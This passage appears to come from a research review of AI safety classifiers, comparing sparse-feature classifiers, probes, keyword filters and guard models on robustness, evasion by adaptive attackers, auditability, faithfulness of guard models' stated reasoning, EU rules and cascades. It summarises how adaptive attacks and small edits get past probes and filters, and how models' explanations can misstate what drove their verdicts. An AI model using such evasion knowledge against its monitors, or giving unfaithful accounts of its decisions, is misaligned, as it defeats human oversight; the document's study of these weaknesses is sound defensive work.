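| Gallifant and colleagues | Sum over all | Last | Features at their best, but with more variation |
| Goodfire | Each token separately | Same | Features |

In Gallifant and colleagues' comparison, only the sparse features included evidence from the whole text. Even using the same pooling rule for both can be unfair to dense activations. The maximum of a sparse feature over all tokens shows whether a concept occurred anywhere in the text, but the maximum of a dense activation coordinate does not. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that this weak baseline of max-pooled dense activations could have produced Anthropic's result in favour of sparse features.

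In a test on 60 tasks, sparse classifiers using the maximum over all tokens beat dense probes on the last token in 19.6% of cases, up from 2.2% when both used only the last token. When the dense probes could also use attention pooling, the share fell to 8.7%. Pooling can't explain Goodfire's result, however, because both of its classifiers classified each token separately.

The text used to train the autoencoder also matters. Bricken and colleagues got better results on synthetic prompts after adding biology texts, and Smith and colleagues' results improved with chat data. Goodfire trained its autoencoder on both English and Japanese, which may have produced features that work in both languages, unlike the "living room" feature.

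Making features sparser does not reliably improve a classifier. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) found that their spam classifier did worse with a larger autoencoder that had about 259 active features per token instead of 408. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that autoencoders with more active features made better classifiers. Goodfire suggests another cause for its success: its autoencoder had only eight features for each number in the activation. Most earlier autoencoders had about 32, which may split a concept into features too narrow to transfer.

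Features may be more useful when labels are missing or wrong. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026), which used no unsafe examples, using features instead of activations raised one detector's average AUROC from 0.692 to 0.806. Kantamneni and colleagues found a single feature for ungrammatical sentences that did better than a dense probe on examples with incorrect labels, perhaps because one feature can't be adjusted to fit the errors. But across their 113 tasks, features had no average advantage when labels were scarce or randomly wrong.

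The type of shift doesn't fully explain which method generalises better. Dense probes did better on Smith and colleagues' new jailbreaks, while features did better on Anthropic's translated prompts and Goodfire's real messages. But translation also caused the "living room" failure, and dense probes did better on Goodfire's English-only data, where there was no shift. A change of language seems to favour features only if the autoencoder has learned features that the languages share.

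## Does sparsity help or hurt against an opponent who adapts?

A sparse classifier, which relies on a few large weights, is easier to evade than one that spreads its weight over many features if an opponent can change only a few features of a text. It can be harder to evade if the opponent can change every feature slightly. Editing a message is usually closer to the first case, so the theory is mostly an argument against sparse word filters. It applies less directly to probes and large language models, which opponents also manage to evade.

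### Accidental and deliberate changes

Accidental changes occur regardless of how the classifier works. A typo is as likely to fall on a word the classifier gives no weight as on the word that decides the verdict, and one typo may cancel the effect of another. An opponent who learns from refusals keeps the changes that helped and drops the rest, so the effects of the kept changes add up. A filter can therefore handle thousands of accidental misspellings and still fail on one deliberate edit.

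For a linear classifier, the worst case has an exact formula. Changing a text's features by δ changes its score by w · δ, where w is the list of weights. If the size of the change is at most ε, the score can fall by at most

largest loss = ε × ‖w‖*.

Here ‖w‖* is the dual norm of the weights, a measure of their size that depends on how one measures the change.

| What is limited | Norm of the change | Dual norm of the weights |
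|---|---|---|
| Total change over all features | L1 | L∞, the largest single weight |
| Straight-line distance | L2 | L2, the square root of the summed squares |
| Change to any one feature | L∞ | L1, the sum of all weights |

Each weight counts by its absolute size. A text stays flagged as long as the largest possible drop in its score is smaller than its margin, the distance between its score and the threshold.

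Suppose two filters flag any text that scores 4 or more, and both give a certain text a score of 10. In the first filter, the score comes from two features with a weight of 5 each. Removing one leaves a score of 5, so an opponent must remove both to avoid the flag. In the second, it comes from twenty features with a weight of 0.5 each. Removing twelve leaves a score of exactly 4, so the opponent must remove thirteen. Both sets of weights add up to 10, but the largest weight in the second filter is a tenth as large as in the first.

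Now suppose the opponent can shift every feature, but by no more than 0.2. Both filters lose at most 0.2 × 10 = 2 points and still flag the text. A third filter has the same twenty weights plus 1,000 weights of size 0.05, half of them negative, whose contributions cancel out in this text. The absolute values of its weights add up to 60, so it can lose 0.2 × 60 = 12 points, which lowers its score from 10 to −2. Keeping this sum, called the L1 norm, small protects against this kind of change, and setting weights to zero is one way to do that.

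### Every penalty assumes an opponent

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, connected this formula to training. Under mild conditions, training an SVM to withstand the worst disturbance of its training data, up to a total size c, gives the same classifier as ordinary training with a penalty of c‖w‖. The norm in the penalty is the dual of the one used to measure the disturbance.

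The L1 penalty that produces sparse classifiers is therefore the right protection against many small changes. A penalty on the largest weight is the right protection against a few large changes, but it pushes the weights towards equal size and leaves few of them at zero. A developer who chooses an L1 penalty to make a word filter readable is thus also protecting it against many small changes, which word filters seldom face.

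Attacks made up of many small changes are well suited to images, where an opponent can alter thousands of pixels without anyone noticing. Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, showed in theory and on handwritten digits that making the input sparse before it reaches the classifier helps defend against these attacks. *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (2018) proves that, with high probability, this multiplies the effect of an attack on a linear classifier by roughly K/N, where N is the number of values in the input and K is the number kept. Keeping 50 values out of 1,000 would cut the effect to about a twentieth.

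### The evidence from spam filters

Kolcz and Teo suggested in 2009 that spreading a spam filter's weights evenly would make it harder to evade, because a spammer would have to change more words. In *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, Li and Vorobeychik (2014) found "severe shortcomings" in reducing the number of features when opponents can replace one feature with an equivalent, such as a synonym. A filter that keeps only one of several equivalent words can be accurate at first, but a spammer can evade it by switching to another.

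Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, used the dual-norm result to explain why evenly spread weights should help. They then trained SVMs with different weight penalties on a public collection of about 75,000 emails, using the 200 most informative words as features. The opponent in their tests knew the filter completely but could change only a limited number of words. As that number grew, the SVM with a penalty on its largest weight lost performance most slowly. It was also the most robust in a test on malicious PDF files.

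Demontis and colleagues also proposed a compromise, which penalises

(1 − ρ) × (sum of the weights) + ρ × (largest weight),

with weights again counted by absolute size. Raising ρ from 0 towards 1 trades sparsity for security. In their experiments, this classifier was much sparser than the most secure one and still reasonably hard to evade. On an image of a handwritten digit, the ranking depended on the type of attack, as the theory predicts. The standard SVM withstood small changes to many pixels better, and the SVM with even weights withstood large changes to a few.

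*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) measures the difference for malicious Android apps. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a standard SVM's detection rate fell to 60% after two feature changes. A version with limits on its weights fell that far only after fifteen. The paper calls this an improvement of about ten times, though its figures give 7.5. On unaltered apps, the limited version's detection rate was slightly lower than the standard SVM's.

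However, the evenness of a classifier's weights is not a reliable measure of its security. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, trained 200 linear spam filters and compared the evenness of their weights with the number of words a spammer would have to change. The correlation was almost zero. Evenness does not account for which words occur in spam, so a filter can have perfectly even weights while a typical message contains only two of its words.

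Zhang and colleagues also showed that a smaller vocabulary need not make a filter easier to evade. They built filters with vocabularies of 100 to 400 words, choosing the words either for accuracy alone or for both accuracy and resistance to evasion. The two kinds of filter were about equally accurate on unaltered email, but the second kind detected significantly more spam under attack at every vocabulary size. Developers who want a short, readable list can therefore recover some security by choosing words this way, although they have to simulate attacks to do it.

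### How far the theory fits real text

The formula counts changes to features. This equals the number of changes an opponent makes to the text if each feature is a separate word, but not if the features are letter fragments, because one changed letter can alter twelve of them. If the twenty features in the example were fragments of the same word, changing one letter could lower the score by 6 points, the filter's entire margin, so spreading weight over many features helps only if they don't disappear together.

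The main limit on an opponent is usually that the message must still work. A threat has to frighten its reader, and an advertisement has to tell buyers what is for sale. When people rewrote spam by hand, the number of changed words was a fair measure of their effort. A language model can reword a whole message in seconds, so needing thirteen changes instead of two may no longer deter anyone. The theory still shows which filter fails first, but the practical difference is probably smaller than for the spam filters of the 2000s.

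### Probes and sparse features

A linear probe is also a weighted sum, so the formula applies to the activations it uses. But an opponent can only choose the text, and the monitored model determines how the activations move in response. They tend to move in many coordinates at once, which makes straight-line distance the natural measure:

loss ≤ ‖w‖₂ × (distance the activation moves).

By this measure, neither sparse nor even weights have a built-in advantage.

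In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) measured these distances for ordinary typos, with no opponent involved. A typo rotated the activation at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees on average and hardly changed its length. Rotating an activation of length R by an angle θ moves it a distance of 2R sin(θ/2), so a 50-degree rotation moves it about 0.85R. About ten tokens later, less than 15% of the rotation remained.

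How typing errors affect a probe depends on which parts of the message it uses. David and colleagues trained several probes on Llama-3.1-8B and tested them with two patterns of errors: a cluster of about three small errors, mostly near the end of the message, and a typo in every second word. The table shows the change in detection rate, in percentage points, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Probe | A few errors near the end | Typos in every second word |
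|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token only | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Linear, mean of last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Small neural network, mean of all tokens | −0.3 | −16.8 |

This resembles the pattern in the theory. The probe that depends on one position is hurt most by a few errors in the wrong place, and the one that averages over all positions is hurt most by errors everywhere. It is only an analogy, because the typos were not chosen to fool the probes and the third probe is not linear.

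Typos lowered the first probe's detection rate from 97.4% to 85.4%. Adding typos to its training data reduced the loss from 12 percentage points to 3.7. Appending a short fixed text to the message and applying the probe there reduced the loss to 0.6 points, because the effect of the typos had mostly faded by that point. An opponent who could choose the changes might lower detection more than these accidental errors did.

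Sparse-autoencoder features seem fragile in a different way. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found that changing a single token could greatly alter which features were active while barely changing the model's activations. A classifier that depends on ten features could be very vulnerable to such changes, though the study tested the features themselves, not a safety classifier.

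One recent result favours sparsity in the chatbot itself rather than in its monitor. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, inserted a sparse autoencoder into each of six language models, so that the later layers received only the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. The median success rate of one automated attack fell from 55% to 19%, and that of another fell from 19% to 10%, even though both attacks were tuned to the modified models.

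Sparser autoencoders gave more protection. On one Gemma model, attacks succeeded 21% of the time with about 310 active features per token and 1% of the time with 11. But the attacks had been tuned to the unmodified model, so this comparison doesn't show how well sparsity would protect against an opponent who adapts. A very sparse autoencoder also discards more information, and some attacks may have failed because the model worked less well.

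### Fixed tests and adaptive tests

A static test uses attacks collected in advance, while an adaptive test lets the attacker respond to the particular classifier. Spam researchers adopted a form of adaptive testing early. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017) describes a developer choosing between an SVM and logistic regression, and assumes a spammer who knows every weight but can change only a limited number of words. Repeating such a test while raising the limit gives a curve instead of a single score, and two filters that score the same on unaltered email can have very different curves.

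Tests of chatbot safeguards have more often been static. Zizzo and colleagues used only fixed datasets and describe protection against more sophisticated attackers as an open problem. The attacks used to test the Iris probe were also recorded in advance. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) found that adaptive attacks bypass most existing defences, including ones that had looked strong in static tests.

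Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques "do not significantly reduce" the success of adaptive attacks. This applies to their best probes and to their cascades with prompted Gemini models, so adding a large model did not solve the problem. Their test set of requests rewritten as stories is labelled "adaptive red teaming", but a model wrote each final prompt in one attempt, without feedback, after a version with feedback had not been significantly more effective. The miss rates on that set therefore don't measure performance against a persistent opponent.

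In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), a probe on a Llama model caught every attack of two kinds that did not use the probe's scores, but only 65% of the adaptive variants aimed at the probe itself. It also caught every attack of another kind, but flagged every harmless text in that test too. The corresponding probe on a Mistral model caught none of the adaptive attacks.

None of these studies tested a sparse classifier and a large one against the same adaptive opponent. The evidence that sparsity hurts comes from linear filters for spam and malware, and the evidence that large models also fail comes from separate experiments with different attacks. This evidence does not show that a large guard model is safe, or that the choice of classifier makes no difference.

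### Does hiding the rule help?

Opponents can read a published keyword list and see at once which words to avoid, so operators often keep their classifiers secret. But in *Strategic Classification*, Hardt and colleagues (2015) argued that secrecy "is not a robust solution", since a rule may leak and outsiders can often work it out from its decisions. They proposed designing classifiers that stay accurate even after publication.

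The spam experiments support this view. Zhang and colleagues simulated a spammer who had no access to the real filter, only to an imitation trained on 500 emails. By changing up to 20 words per message, the spammer got past the real filter almost every time. The spammer knew which words the filter used, so the experiment tested only the effect of hiding the weights. A sparse filter has fewer weights to discover, so hiding them would probably delay a spammer for less time.

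Secrecy can even increase an operator's errors. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, define the "price of opacity" as

error when people must guess the rule − error when they know it.

Their main example is a bank whose applicants adjust their finances to get a loan. If the rule is secret, applicants learn an approximate version from friends or the internet. SCHUFA, the German credit-scoring company, keeps its formula secret, and volunteers pooled their data to try to reconstruct it. Small mistakes in such guesses can lead many qualified applicants to make the wrong adjustments, and the bank then rejects them. In other cases, keeping the rule secret can help.

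*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies an operator who keeps changing the classifier. People see only past versions and respond to a weighted average of them, in which each step back in time multiplies a version's weight by γ. Hiding the current version instead of publishing it can multiply the operator's worst-case number of mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9, because people's responses become harder to predict.

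These models fit misuse detection only loosely. A bank eventually learns who repaid a loan, whereas a chatbot company may never learn which requests it misjudged. Also, most people who adjust a loan application aren't trying to cause harm. The burden on honest users carries over best. A nurse who is refused an answer about overdoses could rephrase the question if the rule were public, while a determined opponent can keep trying whether or not it is.

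Operators could randomise their classifier instead of keeping it secret. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) shows that hiding a fixed classifier loses its advantage once people pool what they have learned. An operator who picks at random among several classifiers can publish the whole set, and the best such mixture is never less accurate than the best single classifier. With a randomised safety filter, though, the same harmless message would sometimes pass and sometimes be blocked.

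Until an adaptive test shows otherwise, an operator should probably assume that opponents will learn the rule and that secrecy will only delay them. Readability can offset some of a sparse filter's weakness, because the operator can find dangerously large weights, or a shortcut like the academic-formatting feature at Anthropic, before an opponent does.

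## What can an auditor check in each kind of classifier?

Readable weights help an operator find a filter's weaknesses, but a regulator may ask whether the filter misses more threats against one group than another, and a user may ask why a post was removed. The table grades how well an auditor with full access to each kind of classifier could answer six such questions.

| Can an auditor... | Keyword filter | TF-IDF classifier | Embedding classifier or probe | Sparse-feature classifier | Fine-tuned encoder or guard model | Prompted judge |
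|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| read the whole rule? | Yes, if the list is short | Partly: too many weights to take in | No: coordinates have no named meaning | Partly: feature labels are approximate | No: millions or billions of weights | Partly: the policy is readable, its application isn't |
| trace one verdict? | Yes: the matching entry | Yes: each word's contribution | Partly: token scores or masked words | Partly: active features and tokens | Partly: masked words | Partly: masked words and stated reasons |
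| reproduce it later? | Yes, with the old list | Yes, with the old weights | Mostly: also needs the old encoder or chatbot | Mostly: also needs the old chatbot and autoencoder | Mostly: close calls can vary | Partly: providers change their models |
| predict the effect of an edit? | Yes | Yes, by arithmetic | No | No | No | No |
| measure error rates by group? | Yes, with labelled texts | Yes, with labelled texts | Yes, with labelled texts | Yes, with labelled texts | Yes, with labelled texts | Yes, with labelled texts |
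| help someone contest a decision? | Partly: shows the match, not the reason for the rule | Partly: shows words without a reason | No: gives only a score | Partly: names a concept, perhaps wrongly | Little: at most a harm category | Partly: gives a reason, perhaps an incomplete one |

The grades for error rates are identical because an auditor can measure errors without knowing how a classifier works. The auditor does need enough labelled texts about each group. If a filter flags 5% of harmless posts about one group and 8% about another, an auditor needs roughly 1,000 harmless posts about each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

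The clearest advantage of word-based classifiers is that an auditor can predict how an edit will change the result. The invented TF-IDF filter described earlier gave "I will hurt you and burn your house" a sum of 2.5 and a 92% probability of harm. Deleting "burn" removes 2.0 from the sum and lowers the probability to 62%, so the filter still flags the text. Deleting "hurt" removes 4.1 and lowers it to 17%, so the text passes. With a language model, changing one word also changes how the model represents other words, so the auditor has to run it again to see the effect.

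For an auditor to reproduce a verdict, the operator has to keep both the text and the exact classifier, and even that may not be enough for a large model. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) tested gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, OpenAI's guard model that reasons about a supplied policy, on instructions to robots. The model's scores clustered so close to 1 that a strict threshold lay within a hundred-millionth of the maximum, and some verdicts changed from run to run. The paper used the majority verdict from three runs.

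### Where a readable rule misleads

An auditor can look up any weight in a 10,000-term classifier but can't keep all of them in mind at once. Reading only the largest weights is a poor substitute, because a small weight on a common word can change more verdicts than a large weight on a rare one.

Weights on correlated words are also hard to interpret. Suppose "gift" and "card" always occur together in the training texts, with equal TF-IDF values. Weights of 2 and 2 then give the same training scores as weights of 5 and −1, because only the sum of the weights affects the score. An auditor who sees the −1 might conclude that "card" is a sign of a harmless text. An L1 penalty rules out the negative weight, but it is the same for 2 and 2 as for 4 and 0, so one of the words may end up with zero weight by chance.

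The names given to sparse features may be incomplete or wrong. *Qwen-Scope* describes the usual way of naming them, in which a language model summarises what the texts that activate a feature most strongly have in common. The name may not describe weaker activations, although these can also contribute to the classifier's verdict.

Aswal and Hudelot (2025), in *LLMSymGuard*, built logical rules from the features of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Only 473 of the 8,192 features had an average activation above their cut-off, and 339 of these responded mainly to function words or stock phrases. One responded to the word "here" in an opening phrase that the researchers put in every prompt. The other 134 responded to meaningful content, but each activated strongly on several categories of harm, so a label naming only one category would be incomplete.

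Aswal and Hudelot's best rule blocks a prompt if at least eight of the 134 features are active on the same token. It blocked 79% of harmful prompts and 22% of harmless ones, while a small Llama Guard flagged 39% of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones. Anyone can follow the rule's logic, but it doesn't show what kind of harm a prompt contains. Aswal and Hudelot also appear to have chosen the rule and its thresholds on the same prompts they report, so both rates may be optimistic.

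Even a rule that an auditor understands completely can be unfair to speakers of a dialect. A keyword list doesn't show which communities use a word as an insult and which use it as a greeting, so an auditor has to test the filter on texts from both.

### Do a model's stated reasons explain its verdict?

A prompted judge's policy is much easier to read than a table of weights. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier is not given the policy and must infer it from thousands of labelled examples. With gpt-oss-safeguard, an auditor can compare the policy supplied to the model with the one the company publishes, then check whether the model's written reasoning applies the supplied policy.

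A readable policy doesn't guarantee that the model follows it. OpenAI's multi-policy test counts an answer as correct only if the label is right under every policy supplied. Even Safety Reasoner, the internal tool on which OpenAI based gpt-oss-safeguard, scored only 52.2%. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) also warns that the models' reasoning can contain hallucinated content, including language that doesn't reflect the supplied policy.

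It is harder to check whether a guard's written reasoning causes its verdict. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 127,465 examples, with and without written reasoning before the verdict. Both versions had an F1 of about 81.4%. Na also had a reasoning guard write its reasoning several times for each text, and the majority verdict changed for only 5% of texts. A probe on the guard's activations gave a confidence score for harm of about 0.67 both near the start of the reasoning and at the verdict. Na concludes that the guard has usually reached its verdict before it starts to reason.

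These results fit that conclusion but don't prove it. Sound reasoning would also lead to the same verdict most of the time. The probe's average confidence could hide rises for some texts and falls for others. The equal F1 scores show that reasoning adds little accuracy on these benchmarks. Altering the reasoning and checking whether the verdict changes would test more directly whether the reasoning affects the verdict.

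The way developers train these guards is another reason to doubt their rationales. In *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), a teacher model receives the correct verdict with the policy and the text, then writes a rationale. A guard trained on such examples learns to write text that supports a label, which is different from using reasons to choose one.

ConsisGuard addresses a more visible problem, which is that some guards identify a harm in their reasoning but then label the text "safe", or describe a text as harmless but label it "unsafe". It was trained only on examples whose rationale fitted both the policy and the verdict, and its internal components for reasoning and deciding were trained to work together. On prompts, the seven-billion-parameter model's score for this consistency rose from 8.0 to 9.4, apparently out of ten.

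An auditor can check this kind of consistency without access to the model's weights. *AdaGuard* (2026) provides a grading scheme that gives the lowest mark to a conclusion that "could be flipped without changing any prior step". *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) asks models to quote the relevant policy text word for word after giving a verdict, so software can check that the quoted rule exists. A mismatch is good evidence of an error, but a match is only weak evidence about what caused the verdict, particularly when the model writes the explanation afterward.

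Experiments outside moderation test the cause more directly. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) removed facts from medical questions and measured how much the answers changed. On one question, Claude's explanations always mentioned the patient's vital signs, which had little effect on its answers. GPT-4o's explanations mentioned the patient's mental status only 10% of the time, although it was one of the most influential facts. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes how reasoning models, too, often leave out hints that clearly influenced their answers. Most of this evidence comes from older models, and none of it measures how often a current moderation judge's explanations misrepresent what influenced its decisions.

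An auditor could also ask a judge which small edit would change its verdict, then make the edit and submit the text in a new conversation, because a model that can see its first answer may adjust the second to fit. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) used this test and found such self-explanations unreliable. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) also considers how small the edit is and whether it changes the words that people consider relevant.

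### When a true reason doesn't help

Someone contesting a decision needs to know every reason that would have been enough on its own for a refusal. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studied this with access-control rules and US benefit rules. In one example, a family applying for public housing had too many assets and also owned a suitable home. Gemma-4-12B correctly explained that the assets were above the limit. If the family reduced them and applied again, it would still be refused because of the home.

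An explanation can help a refused person only if it mentions at least one changeable fact from every set of facts sufficient for refusal. When a request had several such sets, 37% of the explanations that fully stated a true reason would have led to another refusal if the person had acted on them. Checking whether the stated reasons were true did little to identify these failures, but a strong language model could identify them when asked whether acting on the explanation would work.

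The five commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, did much better, citing enough facts in 92–99% of cases with several reasons. However, this measure counts an explanation as successful if any change to the cited facts would work, even if the explanation doesn't identify that change.

If a post contains two banned words and the moderation notice mentions only one, a user who removes that word will find the post blocked again. A keyword filter can list every match with almost no extra computation, though a spammer can also use the list to see what to change. A prompted judge needs instructions to list every violation, and asking for every rule helped most of the models Arunkumar V tested.

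### Auditing a service from outside

Researchers studying a commercial service usually can't see its weights or training data. When Hartmann and colleagues tested five moderation services in 2024, only Amazon disclosed what type of model it used. The researchers therefore had to work from the scores the services returned.

They first compared error rates on four labelled datasets. On texts from ToxiGen, which contains mostly implicit hate speech, Perspective missed 75% of the hateful examples but flagged only 1% of the harmless ones. OpenAI's service missed 33% and flagged 6%. The services' ability to rank texts also varied by group. For texts about disabled people, OpenAI had an AUROC of 0.93 and Google 0.41, which is worse than chance. (The researchers calculated this AUROC on a mixture of half texts about the group and half general texts.)

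To estimate which words caused an error, they used Shapley values. This method hides all the words, reveals them one at a time and records each change in the score. A word's contribution is

average over all possible orders of [score after revealing the word − score before].

Suppose only two words in a text matter, "not" and "hurt". The score is 0.1 with neither word, 0.1 with "not" alone, 0.8 with "hurt" alone, and 0.3 with both. Revealing "hurt" first adds 0.7 and revealing it second adds 0.2, so its contribution is the average, 0.45. The contribution of "not", calculated the same way, is −0.25. The two contributions add up to 0.2, the difference between the full text's score and the score with neither word.

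However, the average doesn't predict the effect of an edit. Deleting "hurt" from the full text lowers the score by 0.2, less than half the word's contribution. Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because a 20-word text has more than a million possible combinations of visible words. Even with approximations, and for misclassified texts only, the requests to Perspective and Microsoft took two weeks.

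An outside audit can become outdated when a provider changes its model. Hartmann and colleagues repeated their first two experiments after about three months and got consistent results, but those tests are now more than two years old. An outside audit also can't detect a problem that nobody thought to include in the test data.

### What a formal guarantee covers

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many inputs that no test could try one by one. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, attempted this for toxicity classifiers that they had built from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each classifier turns a text into a list of numbers x, then computes a weighted sum and flags the text if the resulting probability is high enough. The researchers drew a box around the lists for 10,000 harmful texts and calculated the lowest weighted sum anywhere inside it:

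z_min = Σ min(w_i l_i, w_i u_i) + b

Here l_i and u_i are the lowest and highest values of coordinate i in the box. If z_min is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box.

A box can fail this test even if the classifier flags every text used to draw it. Suppose the weights are 2 and −1, the constant is zero, and the classifier flags scores above zero. Texts at (1, 0) and (3, 4) both score 2, so it flags them. The box around them also contains (1, 4), which scores −2 and would not be flagged, although perhaps no real text would produce that point.

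Every box that Kezins and colleagues tested contained points that the classifier would miss. But some of the harmful texts used to build the boxes scored only 0.002 to 0.07, far below the thresholds. Any box containing one of these texts has to fail, so the proof partly repeats what ordinary testing had shown. A box drawn only around correctly flagged texts would have been more informative.

The researchers also fitted probability distributions to the harmful texts and calculated the share of each distribution that the classifier would flag. This share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. These shares didn't match the classifiers' performance on a test of 200 texts, where Llama had an AUROC of 0.99 and GPT-2 only 0.82. The comparison is harder to interpret because Llama's distribution was simpler and ignored correlations between coordinates.

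Lowering BERT's threshold raised its share from 55% to 100%. The published accuracy implies that BERT then flagged 59 of the 100 harmless test texts, up from six. The guarantee covers only misses, so a classifier that flagged everything would get a perfect result.

These proofs also cover only the classifier's last step, after the language model has turned the text into a representation. Nobody can translate a point in that representation where the classifier fails back into words. With a TF-IDF classifier, an auditor can prove things about the text itself, such as that deleting any two words from a particular message will not get it past the filter.

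### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act focuses on explaining and measuring decisions, and it doesn't require platforms to use readable classifiers. Under Article 17, a hosting service that restricts content must normally give the affected user a "clear and specific statement of reasons". It must describe the relevant facts, the legal or contractual rule, any use of automation, and the ways to appeal. Services don't have to send one for deceptive high-volume commercial content, which includes much spam. The Act was written for services that store users' content, so it may not apply when a chatbot refuses a prompt.

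Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires public reports to include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation. Article 42 requires the largest platforms to break these indicators down by official EU language, but not by the group a post discusses. These platforms must also pay for an independent audit every year. Platforms began collecting data under a common reporting template in July 2025, with the first reports due in early 2026.

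The Act doesn't define a formula for accuracy, and the reported error rate depends on which one a platform uses. Suppose software removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly, and users successfully appeal 20 of the wrong removals. A platform that counts only reversed removals as errors would report an error rate of 2%, although the true rate is 10%. Neither figure includes harmful posts that the software missed.

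Platforms also send their statements of reasons to a public database. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci examined 353 million statements that eight social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, and found many inconsistencies, especially in those from X. A notice can be of little use if the appeal process is poor. Article 20 requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on appeals, and platforms can't leave those decisions entirely to software. In October 2025, the European Commission said that, in its preliminary view, Facebook and Instagram didn't appear to let users explain their objections or submit evidence when appealing.

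### Wikipedia's logged filters

English Wikipedia has used readable rules with public logs since 2009. Its edit filters check each edit before the site saves it. A rule can combine conditions such as account age, edit size and a pattern in the added text. When an edit matches, the software can log it, tag it, warn the editor or block the edit.

A Wikipedia editor whose harmless edit was blocked by a filter can report it on a public page. Volunteers then open the log entry, which identifies the filter and stores details of the edit, and rerun the filter's rule on that edit. They can correct the rule and compare it with earlier versions, which the site keeps. Wikipedia's guidelines recommend running a new filter in log-only mode first, so that volunteers can look for false positives before it affects anyone.

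Some filters are private, especially those aimed at persistent vandals, because vandals could more easily evade a rule they can read. Ordinary editors can't inspect these filters, even though the rules are as readable as the public ones. Filter logs include only the edits that matched, so an auditor can't use them to find what a filter missed.

Much of this system would work with less readable classifiers. The operator of a guard model could store the text, score, threshold and model version for every verdict, test new versions in log-only mode, and let users report errors. But volunteers can repair a Wikipedia filter by changing one condition and can predict the effect, while retraining a guard model may change its verdicts on unrelated texts.

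### Should a readable model be the default?

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. An explanation of an opaque model must be wrong for some inputs, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model itself. If a simple explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, a person affected by a decision can't know whether their case is in the other 10%.

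Rudin also disputes that interpretable models are less accurate. When many models fit the same data about equally well, at least one of them may be simple. In Rudin's example, a short list of rules based on age, sex and the number of previous offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending. Rudin therefore suggests that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable one performs equally well.

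One reply is that reliable performance matters more than understanding. The philosopher Alex London argued this about medicine in 2019, noting that doctors use some treatments because trials show they work, even when nobody knows how.

Readability may not help people find a model's errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked participants to estimate apartment prices with help from a model. Participants who could see a simple model's weights predicted its output better. But those who could see a model's weights were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, perhaps because the extra information distracted them.

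Rudin's argument applies to safety classifiers only if the interpretable model performs as well as the larger one. In Majhi and colleagues' experiments, a word-based SVM nearly matched a far larger language model on familiar prompts but caught far fewer attacks from unfamiliar sources at the thresholds used. Rudin's argument also concerns data with meaningful columns, such as age or previous offences, and a word count is a much less direct measure of what a person means.

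A marketplace that blocks a fixed list of banned products could reasonably follow Rudin's rule, because a keyword filter may work as well as a language model and a seller can see which entry matched. For a chatbot company screening for requests for help building weapons, an interpretable classifier probably won't work as well as a language model, and recall on unfamiliar wording should matter more than a readable rule.

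## When do a small and a large classifier together beat either alone?

An operator can run a small classifier on all traffic and send only the texts it is uncertain about to a large one. This cascade makes fewer errors than either classifier alone if the small one is more accurate on the texts it decides and the large one is more accurate on the rest. Recent cascades built on activation probes seem to meet both conditions, though by a narrow margin. A cascade built on a word-based classifier failed on unfamiliar prompts because that classifier was usually confident when it was wrong.

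### The arithmetic of a cascade

A typical cascade has two thresholds. The small classifier passes a text as harmless if its score is below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is above the upper one. It escalates everything in between to the large classifier, whose verdict is final. A harmful text can therefore get through at either stage:

miss rate = a + e × m

Here a is the share of harmful texts that the small classifier passes, e is the share it escalates, and m is the large classifier's miss rate on the escalated texts.

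Suppose the small classifier receives 1,000 harmful prompts, passes 100, flags 600 and escalates 300 to the large one. If the large classifier misses 10% of those, the cascade misses 100 + 30 = 130 prompts, or 13%. A perfect large classifier would lower this only to 10%, because it never receives the 100 prompts that the small one passed.

Lowering the lower threshold reduces a but sends more traffic to the large classifier:

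cost per text = cost of small classifier + share of traffic escalated × cost of large classifier

Since nearly all traffic is harmless, this share depends mainly on how many harmless texts get middling scores.

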